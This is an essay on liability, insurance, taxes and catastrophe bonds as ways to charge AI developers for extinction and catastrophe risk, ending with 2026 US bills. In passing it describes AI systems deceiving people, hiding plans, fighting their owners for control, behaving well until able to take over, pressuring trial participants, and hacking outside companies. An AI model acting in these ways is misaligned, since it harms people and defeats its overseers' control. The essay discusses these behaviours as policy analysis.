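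In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a fair objection to calculating a bill from Hubinger's estimate. It applies equally to the 0.38% figure, and a lack of data doesn't show that the risk is low.

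Soares preferred a higher number. His claim that 93% of specialists see at least a 10% risk appears to come from a survey by his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Bensinger reports sending two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few other organisations, or had recently left OpenAI, and receiving 44 replies. One question asked about the danger from too little technical safety research, and the other about AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. Of the 44 respondents, 41 (93%) put the risk at 10% or more on at least one question.

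Bensinger urged caution because people's views may have affected whether they replied. The questions were about whether the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, and one respondent pointed out that this could describe a future far better than the present. The survey is decent evidence that specialists were worried in 2021, but an assessor couldn't multiply its answers by the value of a statistical life.

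The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the survey and one in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. At $10 million per life, those estimates imply payments of $500,000 and 67 cents per person. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were probably less suggestible, since many had already considered the subject.

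### Why a market cannot set the price

A commenter on Soares's post doubted that a contract could depend on this probability. Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of belief given what they know, so there is no objective number to write into the contract. Frequentists treat it as how often something happens, and there is no record of past extinctions to count.

Engineers sometimes calculate the risk of a rare accident from the reliability of each safeguard. Another commenter warned against doing this for AI, because in the nuclear meltdowns they knew of, a human error or some other common cause had disabled every safeguard at once. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred and are independent, all three will fail one time in a million, and the payment would be $10 per person. If a single cause disables all three, they will fail together one time in a hundred, and the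 payment would be $100,000 per person.

Soares hoped that prediction markets could provide the number, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. The tournament's organisers had the same problem and rewarded participants partly for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have had better judgement, or just known that most other people's estimates were low.

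The commenter under *Secondary Risk Markets* who asked how premiums would depend on behaviour also considered selling permission directly. A government might auction permits to train three AI systems a year, but the permits would go to the companies that expected the most profit rather than those least likely to cause a disaster. Or a developer might have to buy at least six "yes" votes from a panel of eleven. This would favour projects that looked safer, but it wouldn't reward voters who judged the danger well or penalise those who judged it badly.

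In 2007, Yudkowsky had proposed a way around the payout problem that he called an apocalypse bet. Suppose one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020 and another thinks it will happen in 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold every year from 2010 to 2020. If the world is still going, the first then pays back two ounces a year until 2030. The first person gets the gold while it is still useful, and the second makes a profit if the first is wrong. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would show when people expected an apocalypse. The market would not have distinguished extinction from good events that also made gold worthless, such as the arrival of a friendly superintelligence, so an assessor would still have needed a way to isolate the risk of extinction. A commenter on Soares's post suggested using this bet to price apocalypse insurance better, but couldn't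 work out how.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the bet is just a loan. Taking an ounce now and repaying two in ten years is borrowing at about 7% a year. Some people borrow because they want to spend sooner, others because they think they can invest at a higher return, and an old person with no heirs may expect to die before the debt comes due. The market would therefore show only interest rates, which mix people's preferences about when to have money with their beliefs about whether they will have to repay it. Hanson thought the two would be very hard to separate.

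Another commenter raised Shavell's problem of people who cannot pay what they owe. Someone who expects the end of the world will spend the gold and have nothing left if the world survives. Collateral would protect the lender, but it would tie up the borrower's wealth until after the date they expect it to become worthless, which would remove their reason to bet. Yudkowsky defended the idea, then added a note to his post crediting Hanson with showing why it wouldn't work. In a later comment addressed to his past self, he wrote that Hanson was right and that it was time to move on.

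## Alternatives that charge developers through courts, insurers and investors

A commenter on Soares's post was surprised that it did not mention Hanson's *Foom Liability*, which also proposes to make AI developers pay for the danger they create. Hanson didn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own, which is lower than many people's. He looked for a rule that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little harm if it is low.

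"Foom" is slang for a scenario where an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change along the way, and its owners notice nothing wrong until it can hide from them or fight them off. Hanson expects that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, accidents that do limited harm but could have become catastrophes. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but be unable to do much damage. If near misses are expensive for developers, the precautions they take against them should also make the disaster less likely.

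### Hanson's formula

Hanson would make developers strictly liable, as the law already does with people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. They would have to carry insurance to prove they could pay. They would also owe punitive damages, which are court-ordered payments above the harm the victim suffered. A formula gives the total:

D = (M + H) × F^N

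D is what the developer owes, and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above one. Hanson leaves both open to negotiation. N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that helped cause the harm. Seven concern the AI: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

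If M and H are both $10 million and F is 4, the developer owes $20 million when N is 0 and $1.28 billion when N is 3. If all eight conditions are met, it owes $1.3 trillion. Because of M, the developer would owe $640 million for an accident that met three conditions but did no measurable damage. Hanson later added that the victims should receive only part of this money, and that the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Hanson, said he could see the policy helping if it were enforced worldwide.

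The formula works less well now that companies sell AI agents that handle a wide range of tasks. An ordinary mistake by one of these commercial products could meet two of the conditions and multiply the bill by 16. Lawmakers could reduce F to 2, which would cut that multiplier to 4, but the bill when all eight conditions are met would then fall from $1.3 trillion to about $5 billion.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor with a rival proposal, objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight, although fighting for control seems more alarming than having a wide range of tasks. Many of the conditions are also matters of degree, so a court would still have to decide whether a system that partly improves itself meets the condition for self-improvement. Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would do so by much.

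### Damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts estimate how much harm an AI developer risked and make it pay for that risk. (Tort law lets people sue those who injure them.) He explains the idea in Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview. Suppose an AI system causes a minor accident, and that when its developer released it, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. These risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the developer would owe about $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second, on top of compensating the people hurt in the accident.

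That assumes a system this dangerous is almost certain to cause a minor accident first. If the chance is only one in ten, a court would have to charge ten times as much, or $810 billion, to make the developer's expected bill match the risk.

Weil compares this with what a company stands to gain. A company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion has an expected profit of $50 billion, so it might accept a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If it also faced an expected bill of $80 billion for that risk, it would expect to lose money.

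His example of a near miss is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and perhaps a few hundred suffer serious side effects. The developer presumably believed the system was safe, but could hardly have been 99.9999% sure that it would not fail in some far worse way. In court, experts for each side would tell a jury how large that risk had looked beforehand. The damages would be higher if the precautions needed to prevent this accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

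Weil accepts that juries would often get the number wrong. He thinks this matters little if their errors are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. But errors cancel out only over many cases, and Filan suggested that ten cases would be much better than one. When informed people disagree about extinction risk by a factor of more than a hundred, a single verdict could depend mostly on which expert the jury believed.

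### Why Weil prefers lawsuits to a tax

Weil also considered a tax that developers would pay whether or not anything went wrong, which is close to what Soares describes. Weil, who used to advocate carbon taxes, thinks they suit climate change because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, officials can measure emissions, and nobody could trace a flood to one person's car. With AI, victims can often identify the system that hurt them. But two systems of the same size may differ greatly in danger, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers the same. If regulators could measure the danger accurately before release, Weil says, they could decide which systems to allow instead of taxing them.

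Soares could accept the objection to a tax on size, since he wants premiums to depend on how developers behave. The more serious problem for him is that nobody can yet measure the danger in advance. Weil's juries would also have to estimate the probability of extinction. If a small accident happened before one that caused extinction, they could study it and would have better evidence for their estimate.

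Weil admits this is the main weakness of his scheme. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum anyone can insure. He puts that sum at about $10 billion today, so the limit would be $10 trillion, or a million deaths. At that rate, eight billion deaths come to $80,000 trillion, so punitive damages could cover extinction only if there were 8 million near misses for each extinction. If developers could pay up to $1 trillion, the threshold Weil uses in his paper, it would still take 80,000 near misses.

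So the scheme could work for a rich company that takes a one-in-a-million risk, but not for the risks Soares has in mind. If a developer had a 10% chance of killing everyone and was sure to have one near miss first, the damages would be $8,000 trillion. One commenter on Weil's LessWrong summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, thought the prospect of bankruptcy might be enough of a deterrent. It would be enough for many companies, but Shavell's problem applies again once a risk is large enough to bankrupt the developer.

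In the same discussion, Weil agreed that the scheme would work poorly if AI company leaders expected near misses to be rare. He also worried that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would not cause any small accidents.

Partly for this reason, Weil would also require companies to buy insurance before they train or release an advanced system, and to carry more cover for more dangerous capabilities. An executive who dismisses the risk would then have to persuade an insurer. Even an insurer that ignored extinction would care about paying $80 billion after a near miss.

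American law would need large changes first. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensatory damages. Almost no state allows damages for what a life was worth to the person who lost it, so by strict logic the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil doubts any court would rule that way. He thinks legislators will probably have to change the rules on punitive damages, though he notes that their tort reforms nearly always make it harder to sue.

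### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, fears that companies facing Weil's damages would consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. He proposes that the government instead insure developers and charge them a fee for each training run above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed regularly on how likely each one is.

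Developers would be tempted to understate the risk. Trout would therefore reward respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 15% of the group to call a risk high and 30% do, those who called it high are rewarded. In theory, honest answers earn the most as long as most other people are honest. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's own fee.

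Trout would spend the revenue on safety research, with the government adding more to projects that several developers support. Under the matching formula he recommends, a project that receives $4 million from one company gets no top-up, while one that receives $1 million from each of four companies ends up with $16 million in total.

Of the alternatives, this is the closest to apocalypse insurance. Developers would pay before any harm occurs, and the fee could cover the risk of extinction. Trout gives no price, but at $10 million per life, the fee for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be $80 billion, or $3.4 billion if the government counted only American lives. He concedes in a footnote that a government couldn't pay out after an extinction either. For that risk, the insurance is really a tax, and the people in danger aren't paid and can't refuse.

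Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for similar cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators paid no less for being careful. But he recommends basing his own fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. His fee would have the same flaw unless the survey also asks about each developer's precautions.

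In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout, who now works for an AI insurance start-up, prefers to begin with a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI companies would own together. If they didn't set one up, the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it jointly. He is optimistic that insurers can price rare disasters, and the nuclear industry's experience is encouraging, at least for AI accidents short of extinction. Nuclear insurers once estimated one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while a government report had said one per 20,000 years.

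A proposal published by Lawfare would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for any catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, to give them a reason to monitor each other. This would increase the money available to victims, but Weil estimates the increase at less than tenfold.

### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Daniel Reti and Weil, proposes raising money from investors. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds against hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, which keeps it in safe assets, and the bond's sponsor pays them a high annual return. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which the fund uses to cover the losses.

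Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year to AI disasters. Investors usually demand a premium of several times the expected loss, especially for unfamiliar risks, so a developer would pay 2% plus four to six times 2%, or 10–14% a year. If five leading developers each spent $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

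At $10 million per life, $500 million would cover 50 deaths. Trout estimates that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion, or 20 times as much. The loss of eight billion lives would cost 160 million times the $500 million.

The bonds are also meant to make developers safer, because a developer with a poor score on an independent safety index would pay more. But doubling a developer's annual cost for a bad score would add only $10 million, and the leading companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume, which could be true, but only of disasters that investors expect to survive.

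A bond could pay out after a court ruling, when industry-wide losses pass a certain total, or when someone detects a specified event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources on its own. Such an event might occur before anyone is hurt, so the money could arrive in time to be used.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who sets the amount | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
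| Soares's apocalypse insurance | Putting people at risk | Left open | Everyone at risk |
| Hanson's formula | Harm from an AI system | Whoever chooses M and F, and a court that counts the conditions | Victims and a wider group |
| Weil's punitive damages | A near miss | A jury, after hearing experts | Victims and possibly a safety fund |
| Trout's state insurer | A large training run | A government agency, using an expert survey | The government, which funds safety research |
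| Catastrophe bonds | An annual charge, then a payout after a defined event | Investors and a safety index | Investors each year, and victims after a disaster |

### Insurers and lawmakers in late 2026

The insurance that Hanson and Weil would require is hard to buy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, enough to compensate for 30 deaths at $10 million each.

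If a law required $10 billion of cover today, it might therefore stop AI development until insurers were willing to provide it. Soares would presumably welcome that, but CSIS wants to avoid it and suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of nuclear plants. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it helps to compensate victims but does little to discourage catastrophic risks. A cap would also subsidise risk, which is what Soares objects to in limited liability.

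Insurance also depends on liability law, since a company that never has to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to California's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. By autumn 2026 the Trump administration was promoting liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold creators liable for what they build. But legal experts quoted in Eastland (2026), *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, doubted that existing law was strong enough. Few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. The main US hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves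 rogue-agent blame unclear*.

This had become a practical problem. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside companies and government websites. Some of these may be the near misses that Hanson and Weil would charge for. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responded with a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill also covers companies that operate AI agents and includes criminal liability.

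On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, the strict liability that Hanson and Weil want. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that would instead give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Some states were considering less liability. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), would protect developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and not acted intentionally or recklessly.

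As lawyers and reporters describe them, none of these bills would require insurance or charge a developer before harm occurs. The same is true of a model state law, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). Its findings state that frontier AI could do more damage than any victim could absorb or insure against, but the Act doesn't require developers to show that they could pay. It imposes strict liability only after an AI system has killed at least 100 people, injured at least 500, seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. If an AI system escaped control and killed 20 people without meeting any of these thresholds, its developer would owe nothing under the Act, even if the system had nearly killed everyone.
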